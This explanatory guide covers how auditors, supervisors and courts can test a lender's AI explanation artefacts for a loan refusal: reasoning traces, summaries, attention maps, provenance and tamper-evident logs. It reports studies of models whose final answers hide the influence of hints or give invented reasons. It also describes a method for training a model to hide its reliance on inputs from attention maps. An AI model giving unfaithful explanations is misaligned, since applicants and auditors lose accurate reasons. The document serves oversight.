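The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, so withdrawing them did not change the regulation or its commentary, but US lenders lost the bureau's clearest warning about saliency maps and similar methods. An auditor can still ask how a lender validated its map, because a lender that hasn't checked an approximation can't know whether it accurately describes the factors behind a decision.

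### US guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors mainly care whether a model works and whether the bank controls it. SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on this from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The other two federal bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

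The new guidance is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, because the technology is new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional credit scoring model but would not cover the lender's system.

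The principles are still useful for judging a file. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and have enough independence and influence to get it changed. The compliance officer's cover sheet contains no evidence of this. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, and says that validation should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. This is difficult for refused loans because the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

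Seven months later, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave examiners a separate framework for generative AI and AI agents. The title refers to an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, so the framework also applies to systems that do not outperform people. It covers credit decisions, among other uses. Its sixteen components include testing, documentation and independent challenge, and the OCC advises that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow.

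The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, but acknowledges that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B still requires banks to give their reasons, so the framework does not permit unexplained refusals. The objection is stronger as a criticism of supervision, because a duty to give true reasons has little effect if examiners don't check them.

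Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions and document lists that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

Some in the industry want supervisors to rely more on traces. An article in Open Banker argues that regulators should tell banks they do not need to open the "black box" and can instead record enough of a system's steps to link an error to a particular component or input. The article concedes that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The proposal makes sense for identifying which tool or data source failed, but such a record would not establish the principal reason for refusing a loan.

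### The UK

UK data protection law also gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions. UK courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account but are not bound by it. The Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms' communications with retail customers to be clear, fair and not misleading. Even a well-written refusal letter would be hard to reconcile with that duty if it gave a false reason.

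The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out systems. A lender can use the examples to compare its explanations and records with those of other firms. Following an example doesn't prove that a particular explanation is true.

Firms may not understand their systems well enough to provide such proof. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. One reason for the partial understanding was that firms used models from outside suppliers. The fourth survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), may have newer figures.

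### What auditors count as good evidence

Auditors routinely have to judge documents that the audited company produced. *International Standard on Auditing 500* (ISA 500) sets out how to do this in audits of financial statements. An accountant who examined the lender's claim about postcodes would work under ISAE 3000, a related standard for other kinds of assurance. Both require "sufficient appropriate" evidence, which means enough evidence that is reliable and relevant to the conclusion. Auditors need more evidence where the risk of error is higher, but under ISA 500 a larger quantity may not make up for poor quality.

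Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a source independent of the company. Evidence that auditors obtain directly, for example by watching a control operate, is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, for example by asking staff about the control. Original documents are more reliable than copies. The company's own records are more reliable when it has good controls over how it produces them.

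Evidence from the audited company ranks lower partly because the company has an interest in the result and chooses what to hand over. An auditor shown one loan refusal can't tell whether the lender picked it from fifty. A document can also contain errors or edits introduced after the event it records. This ranking is a general rule with exceptions, since an outside source may be badly informed. Auditors can use company information, but ISA 500 requires them to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for their purpose, including, where necessary, by obtaining evidence that it is accurate and complete.

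ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to have suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks for measuring the claim being audited. There is no agreed benchmark for the claim that a reasoning trace is faithful. The lender and the auditor would first have to replace that claim with something measurable, such as how often the trace mentions a field when changing that field changes the recommendation.

An auditor can give *reasonable assurance* or *limited assurance* about a claim. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion that the claim is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A limited assurance report on a lender's explanations therefore does not confirm that they are true.

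### One reasoning trace as audit evidence

How good the lender's reasoning trace is as evidence depends on the conclusion an auditor wants to draw from it.

If the auditor wants to know what text the model generated before it recommended refusal, the trace is directly relevant. It is reliable if the lender stored the original, protected it from editing and can match it to the event log. One trace is sufficient because the conclusion is about one event.

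If the conclusion is that low income caused the refusal, the trace is still relevant, but its reliability is much more doubtful. An auditor could rerun the application and collect a new trace directly. The lender couldn't have edited that trace, but the reasons in it might still differ from what produced the model's answer. Reading a trace is a little like asking an employee why they did something, and under ISA 500, inquiry alone isn't normally enough. Rerunning the application with a higher income would be better evidence, because the auditor would see whether the recommendation changes.

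The trace is barely relevant to the officer's claim that the postcode played no part. ISA 500 gives a similar example from accounting. An auditor can check whether a company has overstated its debts to suppliers by examining the debts in its books. But a missing debt is not in the books, so to check for understatement the auditor has to look elsewhere, such as at unpaid invoices and later payments. The officer's claim is also about a possible omission, so the auditor has to look outside the trace, and more traces that don't mention the postcode would not help much.

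One applicant's reasoning trace is not sufficient evidence of how the system treats applicants in general. Language models often generate text with some randomness, so even the same application can produce a different trace on a second run.

### Reliability in US courts

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets a test for technical evidence that is close to the auditor's idea of reliability. The party offering an expert's opinion must show it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, and that the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

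Suppose a refused applicant sued over discrimination and the lender called an expert to present the saliency map. The expert would have to defend both the method in general and its use on this model and this credit application, including the choice of value to replace a removed field. To admit the evidence, the judge would have to find the method and its use reliable enough for the judge or jury to consider the expert's opinion, but would not yet have to decide whether the map was accurate.

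The outcome is less certain if the lender submits the map or trace without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to deal with this. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would apply Rule 702's reliability conditions to machine-generated evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness presented it, but would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

Rule 707 is not in force. The public comment period ended in February 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that in May the advisory committee responsible for the draft decided to gather more input, including at a small conference in autumn 2026. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that in June the committee that oversees federal court rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Bloomberg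 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it says existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others fear the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If Roth is right, parties can keep using AI evidence without a human expert while the rule is delayed, a gap the rule was supposed to close.

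If a lender offers a reasoning trace without expert testimony, the applicant's lawyer can, for now, still argue that it is irrelevant or misleading, or demand proof that it is authentic. Authentication would usually establish only that the lender's system generated the text, so the lawyer should separately contest whether the text describes how the system reached its recommendation.

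## Stating the claim and checking the source of the artefact

Before testing an artefact, an auditor should find out what the company wants it to prove and where it came from. Both steps take little technical skill, and each can save a lot of work. For example, measuring how faithful a reasoning trace is would be pointless if a lender generated it after the decision, using a different model from the one that made the decision.

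### Five claims

A lender could use a file like this one to support any of five claims:

- **An event happened.** The system processed this application and recommended refusal.
- **A factor influenced the decision.** Low income contributed to the refusal.
- **A factor did not influence the decision.** The postcode played no part.
- **A person could understand and override the system.** The employee who confirmed the refusal could judge the recommendation and reject it.
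- **The decision was correct.** The lender was right to refuse the loan under its own policy and the law.

The event log is the natural evidence for the first claim, and a rerun with a higher income is the natural evidence for the second, but the claim about the employee needs evidence about that person.

Even an unfaithful trace can help show that a decision was correct, because a reader can check its argument. The €300 a month in the lender's trace, for instance, matches the figures on the application form. If the lender's policy requires at least €400 to be left over, refusal follows from the policy, whatever led the model to recommend it. The refusal could still be discriminatory if the lender approves applicants with the same budget in other postcodes.

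### Why "the postcode played no part" is the hardest claim

Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model computed. The lender's trace leaves out the postcode, along with the applicant's name and the date, but this doesn't prove that any of them had no effect. The missing postcode would be evidence only if the model's traces reliably included postcodes whenever they affected the decision, and the lender has not tested this.

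The saliency map gives the postcode a small effect, but even a small effect can change the result when an application is close to the approval threshold.

A single example can show that a factor has an influence, but not that it never has one. The postcode might matter only for borderline applicants, or only in combination with a particular job. If the auditor reran this application with one other postcode and got another refusal, they would therefore learn only about this applicant and those two postcodes.

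The lender can make the claim easier to support by narrowing it. Suppose it draws 300 applications at random, replaces each postcode with one from a different area, and finds that no recommendation changes. It could then be about 95% confident that such a swap changes fewer than 1% of recommendations (3/300, by the statistical "rule of three"). With 20,000 applications a year, that could still mean up to 200 changed recommendations. A supervisor can check this result and decide whether the limit is low enough, which is impossible with the broader claim that the postcode "played no part".

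### Access tiers and properties

Li and colleagues' scale of four *access tiers* can be used to record what an artefact is and what it can support. The scale starts with the model's internal computation and moves further from it with raw traces, then processed traces, then user-facing explanations.

The lender's attention map belongs to the first tier. The trace belongs to the second if it is raw and the third if it is a summary. A refusal letter to the applicant would belong to the fourth. The saliency map has no obvious place if the analyst made it by deleting fields and rerunning the model, since that procedure uses only inputs and outputs. An artefact from a closer tier is not automatically better evidence, because a test of inputs and outputs can reveal more about the postcode's effect than an attention map can.

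Li and colleagues also separate four properties that people often confuse when they call a model's reasoning transparent.

| Property | Question | What would show it in the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | The lender hands over a trace |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the output? | The model represents the tight budget internally, and this representation affects the recommendation |
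| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Altering one component predictably changes the postcode's effect |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect the behaviour better than a baseline? | A reviewer picks out the refusals that the postcode influenced, in cases they have not seen before |

The baseline in the last row matters because influenced cases may be rare. If the postcode influenced 5 refusals out of 100, a reviewer who clears every refusal is right 95% of the time but misses all 5. Monitorability also depends on the reviewer, so a good result for a trained investigator doesn't show that the lender's employees would do as well.

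The lender's file establishes visibility, but the officer's conclusion requires at least faithfulness. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish another, and their experiments support this. Localizability matters less to a supervisor, because a behaviour can be real even when it is spread too widely through the model for researchers to isolate.

### A licensing statement for the lender's file

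To keep these properties apart, Li and colleagues want every claim about a trace to come with a *licensing statement*, which lists the links between the evidence and the conclusion and marks each as supported, unsupported or assumed. The term does not refer to legal permission. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, conditionally licensed if at least one is assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported. The statement should also specify a possible test for each assumed link.

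In the worked example, a university audits a tutoring assistant that may defer too readily to authority. The statement justifies using a monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

The same form, filled in for the lender, looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether the postcode influenced one refusal |
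| Properties needed | Faithfulness of the trace, and a reviewer's ability to detect the postcode's influence from it |
| Scope | One application and one run, both selected by the lender |
| Artefact and tier | A reasoning trace; the lender does not state whether it is raw or summarised |
| Method and comparison | The compliance officer read the trace; there was no baseline |
| From model to trace | Assumed. Test: change the postcode in many applications and see whether the traces mention it when the recommendation changes |
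| From original trace to filed text | Assumed. Test: compare the filed text with the stored original |
| From trace to recommendation | Assumed. Test: edit the reasoning and see whether the recommendation changes |
| From trace to reviewer | Assumed. Test: give the reviewer traces from cases where the postcode's influence is known |
| Licensed | The filed text gives low income as the reason and does not mention the postcode |
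| Conditionally licensed | Low income led to the refusal; the postcode played no part |
| Not licensed | No conclusion so far, because the lender has not tested any link |

The last two rows show that the scheme can leave a lender worse off for testing a claim. The officer's claim is conditionally licensed only because nobody has tested it. According to Li and colleagues, a link can count as unsupported when the evidence is merely inconclusive, so a lender that ran a test and got an unclear result would drop from a conditional licence to "not licensed".

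An auditor can remove this incentive by treating a conditional licence as a list of outstanding tests and giving it no weight as evidence. The statement is still useful to the lender's officer because it shows that the word "prove" depends on four untested assumptions.

### Matching the artefact to the decision

The only justified conclusion in the table is about the text in the file. To connect that text to the refusal, the auditor needs its *provenance*, the record of where it came from. The auditor should be able to match the artefact to the original decision by model version, settings, prompt, application data and run. A model's name may not identify the version, because suppliers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

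The prompt includes the lender's standing instructions to the model as well as the application form. A reader needs both to tell whether the model received the postcode and whether it was instructed to ignore it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which seeing the prompt also substantially affected how much summaries and traces helped readers predict whether a model's answer was correct.

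A lender that lacks the original trace may generate a replacement. It can run the loan application through the model again, which may produce different reasoning, or ask the model afterwards why it recommended refusal. Text the model generates after its recommendation cannot have influenced that recommendation. Either replacement may be useful, but the lender should label it with the date and method used to generate it.

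The log of the original request can reveal an unlabelled replacement. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, newer Claude models by default return an empty field in place of the reasoning summary. OpenAI also leaves summaries out unless the customer asks for them. If the lender did not ask for a summary in the original request, the trace in its file must have come from somewhere else. Claude can also skip reasoning for a simple request, in which case no trace ever existed.

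Saliency maps always require extra work alongside or after the decision, so a map dated later than the decision is not a problem if the analyst used the same model and input. An attention map is more suspicious if it comes from a company that rents a proprietary model. If the supplier does not give customers the attention weights, the company may have produced the map from a different model, and the auditor should ask which model it used.

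Reruns need similar care when the system handles an application in several steps. Some OpenAI models can use reasoning from earlier steps, which the customer can store only in encrypted form. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's system discards that stored reasoning if someone edits the text before it. An auditor who changes the postcode at the start of a saved conversation and replays only the last step would therefore change both the postcode and the reasoning available to the model. Running the whole process from the beginning with each postcode is safer.

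### Raw and summarised traces

A lender that uses one of the best-known commercial models probably has no raw traces to submit. Anthropic's documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also offers summaries instead of the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

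If the lender's system runs on Claude, the model that made the recommendation therefore did not write the "reasoning trace" in the lender's file. Even if that model's raw reasoning had mentioned the postcode, the summarising model could have left it out. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a factor can be legally important without being a key idea in the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that one summary covered only closing remarks about formatting.

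Auditors can often detect a summary from the lender's usage records. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, and OpenAI and Google report how many tokens it took. If the records show 4,000 tokens of reasoning and the trace in the file is 200 words long, the file holds a small part of what the model generated.

The companies also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which customers cannot read but can send back so that the model can continue from it. The lender might still store this copy in case an authority later persuades the supplier to decrypt it, but the companies do not present it as audit evidence.

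Suppliers may have good reasons for withholding raw traces, but those reasons don't make a summary better evidence. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, and OpenAI describes some of its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as a safeguard against distillation (training one model on another's output).

A lender that needs raw traces could seek a special agreement with the supplier, or download an open-weight model and run it itself. *Extended thinking*, an older Anthropic documentation page, told customers to contact the sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models. Anthropic may not offer this for newer models. OpenAI has released an open-weight model called gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can return the raw trace. With an open-weight model, the lender would also have access to the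 attention weights, though it might have to accept a less capable model.

### What a tamper-evident record proves

Even a raw trace is poor evidence if someone could have edited it between the refusal and the audit. Keeping the trace for the legally required period does not rule this out, but a *tamper-evident* record lets an auditor detect later changes. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small piece of software that keeps such a record.

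The software calculates a *hash* for each entry, a short code derived from the text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. Each entry's hash also covers its position in the record and the hash of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain. Suppose someone changes "postcode" to "income" in entry 50. The auditor recalculates the hashes and finds that the one for entry 50 no longer matches the stored one. If the editor also replaces the stored hash of entry 50, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 51.

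Nakrani tested the software by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries in 2,000 trials, and it detected every change. The design makes this result unsurprising, but the test shows that the program works as intended. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, so processing time is a weak excuse for not keeping such a record.

The record can also store a document's hash instead of the document. The lender could log the hash of the application form without copying the applicant's personal data into the log. An auditor who later receives the form can hash it to check that it is the version the lender recorded. Each entry links to the ones it depends on, so the auditor can trace the refusal back through the employee's confirmation and the model's output to the form.

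Someone who controls the whole record can still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, the lender would have to regularly deposit the latest hash with a party outside its control, such as an independent timestamping service. Nakrani's software does not yet do this. An auditor told that a log is "cryptographically secured" should therefore ask who holds the outside copy and when they received it.

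The method also depends on the lender having recorded events honestly. It cannot show whether the lender ran the application five times and logged only the run with the most convenient trace. Even with honest recording, an intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the text since it was logged, and the reasons in it may still be false.

### Files that contain only the final explanation

Some files contain no trace, only the explanation the model gave with its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how much of the trace such an explanation can leave out. The study gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's support for a wrong option or an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Young then searched the thinking text and the final answer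 separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

For an auditor who has only the final answer, the most useful comparison is among the 7,056 cases where the answer did not mention the hint. The thinking text mentioned it in 82% of them. Young selected only cases in which the model had chosen the hinted option, so this figure applies to cases where a hint had apparently swayed the model. It does not show how often explanations that don't mention a hint hide something in general.

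Many of the silent answers were just a letter such as "C", without reasons. These are less relevant to a lender, whose explanations would normally give reasons. Young also found answers with invented reasons. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported the correct option, but its answer defended the hinted one with an argument about diluted urine that was not in its thinking text. A refusal letter based on such an answer would look complete.

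The share of cases where the hint appeared only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a lender can't assume the average applies to its own model. A length limit cut off some Step-3.5-Flash answers, which probably raised its figure. The study also did not test proprietary models or loan decisions.

A model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced it. For the professor hint, Young searched for "professor", "expert" and "authority", which would also count a model that mentioned the professor only to disagree. Search terms for other hints, such as "pattern" and "source", can appear for unrelated reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. Young also counted a model as influenced whenever it chose the hinted wrong option, which may include questions it would have got wrong anyway. The figures are better evidence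 of a gap between the two texts than of how often either one accurately reflects the hint's influence.

That gap is large enough to affect what an auditor should accept. If the final explanation mentions the postcode, the auditor has good reason to investigate. If it doesn't, the auditor should ask for the raw trace, or for reruns with other postcodes if the supplier withholds the trace. A raw trace that doesn't mention the postcode still doesn't show that the postcode had no influence, since 11.8% of Young's cases had no hint-related words in either the trace or the final explanation.

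## Testing an attention map

An attention map shows only one step of the model's computation, so an auditor can't conclude anything from a dark patch over the income field without knowing what happens after that step.

### From attention weights to the output

To update one position in the text, an attention head uses three kinds of vector (lists of numbers). The position it is updating has a *query* vector, and every position it can draw on has a *key* vector and a *value* vector. The head compares the query with each key to get a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write the two steps like this:

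αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √d)

output = Σₜ αₜ vₜ

Here q is the query, kₜ and vₜ are the key and value at position t, d is the dimension of the key vectors, and Σ is a sum over all positions. An attention map shows the weights αₜ. It does not show the value vectors, which carry the information the head passes on, or what later layers do with that information. In the small model that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, the final layer can cancel a position's value vector completely, so that the position has no influence on the answer even if its weight is large.

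Suppose the lender's model had one attention layer with a single head, and attended to three fields of the form. The model adds the fields' contributions into a score, and a higher score makes refusal more likely. A field's effect per unit of weight is how much it would add to the score if it received all the attention. This effect depends on the field's value vector and on the final layer. The figures are invented.

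| Field | Weight on the map | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the refusal score | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 10% |
| Postcode | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Employer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% |

The postcode contributes 0.60 of the 0.72 total, but the attention map for this decision is darkest over income. The lender could file that map without altering anything.

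The map would also look the same if income had an effect of −0.1 and counted in the applicant's favour. As Lopardo and colleagues point out, attention weights can't show whether an input pushes towards an answer or against it, because they are never negative.

### Why there is no single attention map

A real language model repeats this step in many heads and layers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each, which produces 1,152 weights for the same piece of input. The model also computes new weights for every token it generates. If the lender's model were that size and wrote a trace of 500 tokens, each token in the income field would have 576,000 weights by the end. Somebody reduced all of these weights to one shade on the lender's map.

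One way to make an attention map look convincing is to show a single head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances that the model's answer mentioned. Two heads in other layers gave high weights to text that seemed unrelated to the question. Anyone who wants a convincing map will pick the head in layer 19, perhaps in good faith. But they can recognise it as the "good" head only because they already have a view of which text should matter.

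Another way is to combine the heads, usually by taking the average or maximum weight for each token. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the two methods can produce very different explanations. Suppose nine heads out of ten give income a weight of 0.3 and the postcode nothing, while the tenth gives income 0.1 and the postcode 0.9. Income then gets 0.28 and the postcode 0.09 on the averaged map, compared with 0.3 and 0.9 on the map of maximums. A lender could truthfully describe either map as "the model's attention".

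Combining layers is harder, because after the first layer each position may already hold information from other parts of the form. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), people who read a map assume that a position in a deep layer still represents the word it started as, and that attention follows the flow of meaningful content. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the weaknesses of *transformers* (the design behind current language models), reports that weights become more spread out in deeper layers, which makes it difficult to trace a prediction to particular inputs.

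*Attention rollout* is meant to account for this mixing. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it averages each layer's table of weights, A, with a table I in which every position attends only to itself, then multiplies the resulting tables, (A + I)/2, across all layers. This is a more defensible summary than one arbitrary layer, but it still leaves out the value vectors, so it would not have found the postcode in the worked example.

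### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights do explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They tested both ideas on tasks that included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

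In their first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.4 to 0.5 for diabetes records, but only about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball. For film reviews, it rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step. This suggests that attention becomes harder to interpret once the model has mixed information between words, as language models do in every layer. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the correct measure of a word's importance, but they found that gradients usually agreed more closely with the results of deleting words one at a time than attention agreed with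 either.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste". They constructed weights that were mostly on "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They could often find very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them revealed the diagnosis.

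Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. In models trained to classify reviews and questions, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and reran the final step. The decision stayed the same in at least 84% of cases in each of the four datasets, although these models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. This may be partly because the text is repetitive. If several sentences in a question are obviously about sport, the model can still choose "sports" without one of them.

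Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, until the model's decision changed. This often took fewer removals than a random order. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention step, ranking the weights by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by size on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it took more. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

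The best-known reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the low correlations convincing but objected to the constructed weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The table gives some of the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

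| Test | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Trained the model with equal weights for all words | F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles |
| Random seeds | Trained the same model eight times from different random starting points | Weights stayed similar for sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes |
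| Guided simple model | Gave the trained weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation | F1 for diabetes was 0.753 with the trained weights and 0.404 with equal ones |
| Trained adversary | Trained a second model to copy the predictions while using different weights | It succeeded, but with less extreme differences; its weights gave the simple model an F1 of only 0.503 for diabetes |

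The simple model's results are good evidence that trained weights contain information about which words matter. The adversary's success is evidence against treating attention maps as explanations, because two complete models could make nearly the same predictions with clearly different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

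That answer is reasonable for a researcher looking for clues, but it doesn't help the lender's compliance officer, who claims that the postcode played no part. To support that claim, the map has to rule out other explanations. If attention is only one explanation among several, the postcode could still have been decisive even when the map is dark over income.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose. People who present attention as an explanation usually want to know which inputs mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to measure that, and they typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights come from one point in it. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova accept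 that attention may suit other goals, such as helping people finish a task faster. The lender could reasonably use a map to direct its employees to the income field, as long as it didn't file the map as proof of how the model decides.

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) describe a method for training a model to put little attention on selected words while still relying on them. In principle, a lender could use this method to give an auditor an attention map that shows little attention on the postcode, even though the model relies on it.

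### Evidence from transformers

Most models in the 2019 papers were small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and typically had a single attention step near the end. Bastings and Filippova caution that findings on such classifiers may not generalise. Random attention weights barely affect these classifiers, but a translation model gets much worse when its attention weights are made equal. Current language models are transformers, which rely far more on attention, so one might expect their weights to be more informative.

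The mathematics supports this only partly. For a one-layer transformer, Lopardo and colleagues derived an exact formula for a gradient explanation and an approximate one for LIME, a method that deletes random words and fits a simple model to the results. Both formulas multiply the attention weight by the value vector and the final layer, so attention is one part of a better explanation. In a six-layer model they trained, the average attention weights in the first layer had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the LIME scores on one film review. A single review is weak evidence, and they warn that the analysis may not apply to deeper models.

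Later work suggests that attention does become less informative in deeper transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) examined whether attention reveals which variables in a dataset influence which others. Attention revealed this fairly well in one-layer transformers but revealed little in deep ones.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested four open-weight language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculate a token's share of the attention output by multiplying three numbers: its attention weight, the size of its value vector relative to the output, and how closely the value vector's direction matches the output's. The shares add up to 1, and a token that opposes the output has a negative share. To compare this measure with simpler ones, they blanked out the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded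 how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention performed worst, including the size of the value vector helped, and including its direction as well worked best. Because these shares describe only the output of an attention layer, they don't measure how much a token contributed to the final recommendation.

The clearest case of a large weight with a small effect is the *attention sink*, a token, often the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was typically only 5% to 30% of the usual size. The lender's analyst may have left this token off the map because it has no meaning for a reader. That would be sensible, but the analyst should note the omission on the map. If the first token took 0.90 of the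 weight and income took 0.05, income would have half of the remaining weight and could look dominant after rescaling.

Auditors can't ignore every sink, because identical maps can have opposite meanings in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in models that process images as well as text. In several model families, the sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the output. In Gemma-4, tokens with the same attention pattern supplied most of the output.

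Whether an input in a pale patch can still have a large effect on the output matters more for the officer's claim. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports such a case in a transformer trained on a number theory problem with inputs at numbered positions. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers intervened on the positions one at a time, position 31 had the largest effect on the output, although it had received almost no attention, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions mattered, but it was misleading about which ones.

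Some recent methods extract reliable explanations from attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging all heads was quite inaccurate for some models, so they learned a weight for each head. They deleted random parts of many example inputs, measured the effect on the model's answer, and fitted the weights to predict these effects. On new inputs, the weighted combination was about as accurate as methods that repeat the deletions for each input. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score tokens by how consistently they receive the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less memory and 30% less delay. Both groups constructed their scores carefully and checked them against the model's behaviour, so their results would support the lender's map only if the lender had used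 such a method and checked it on loan applications.

### Four checks on the lender's map

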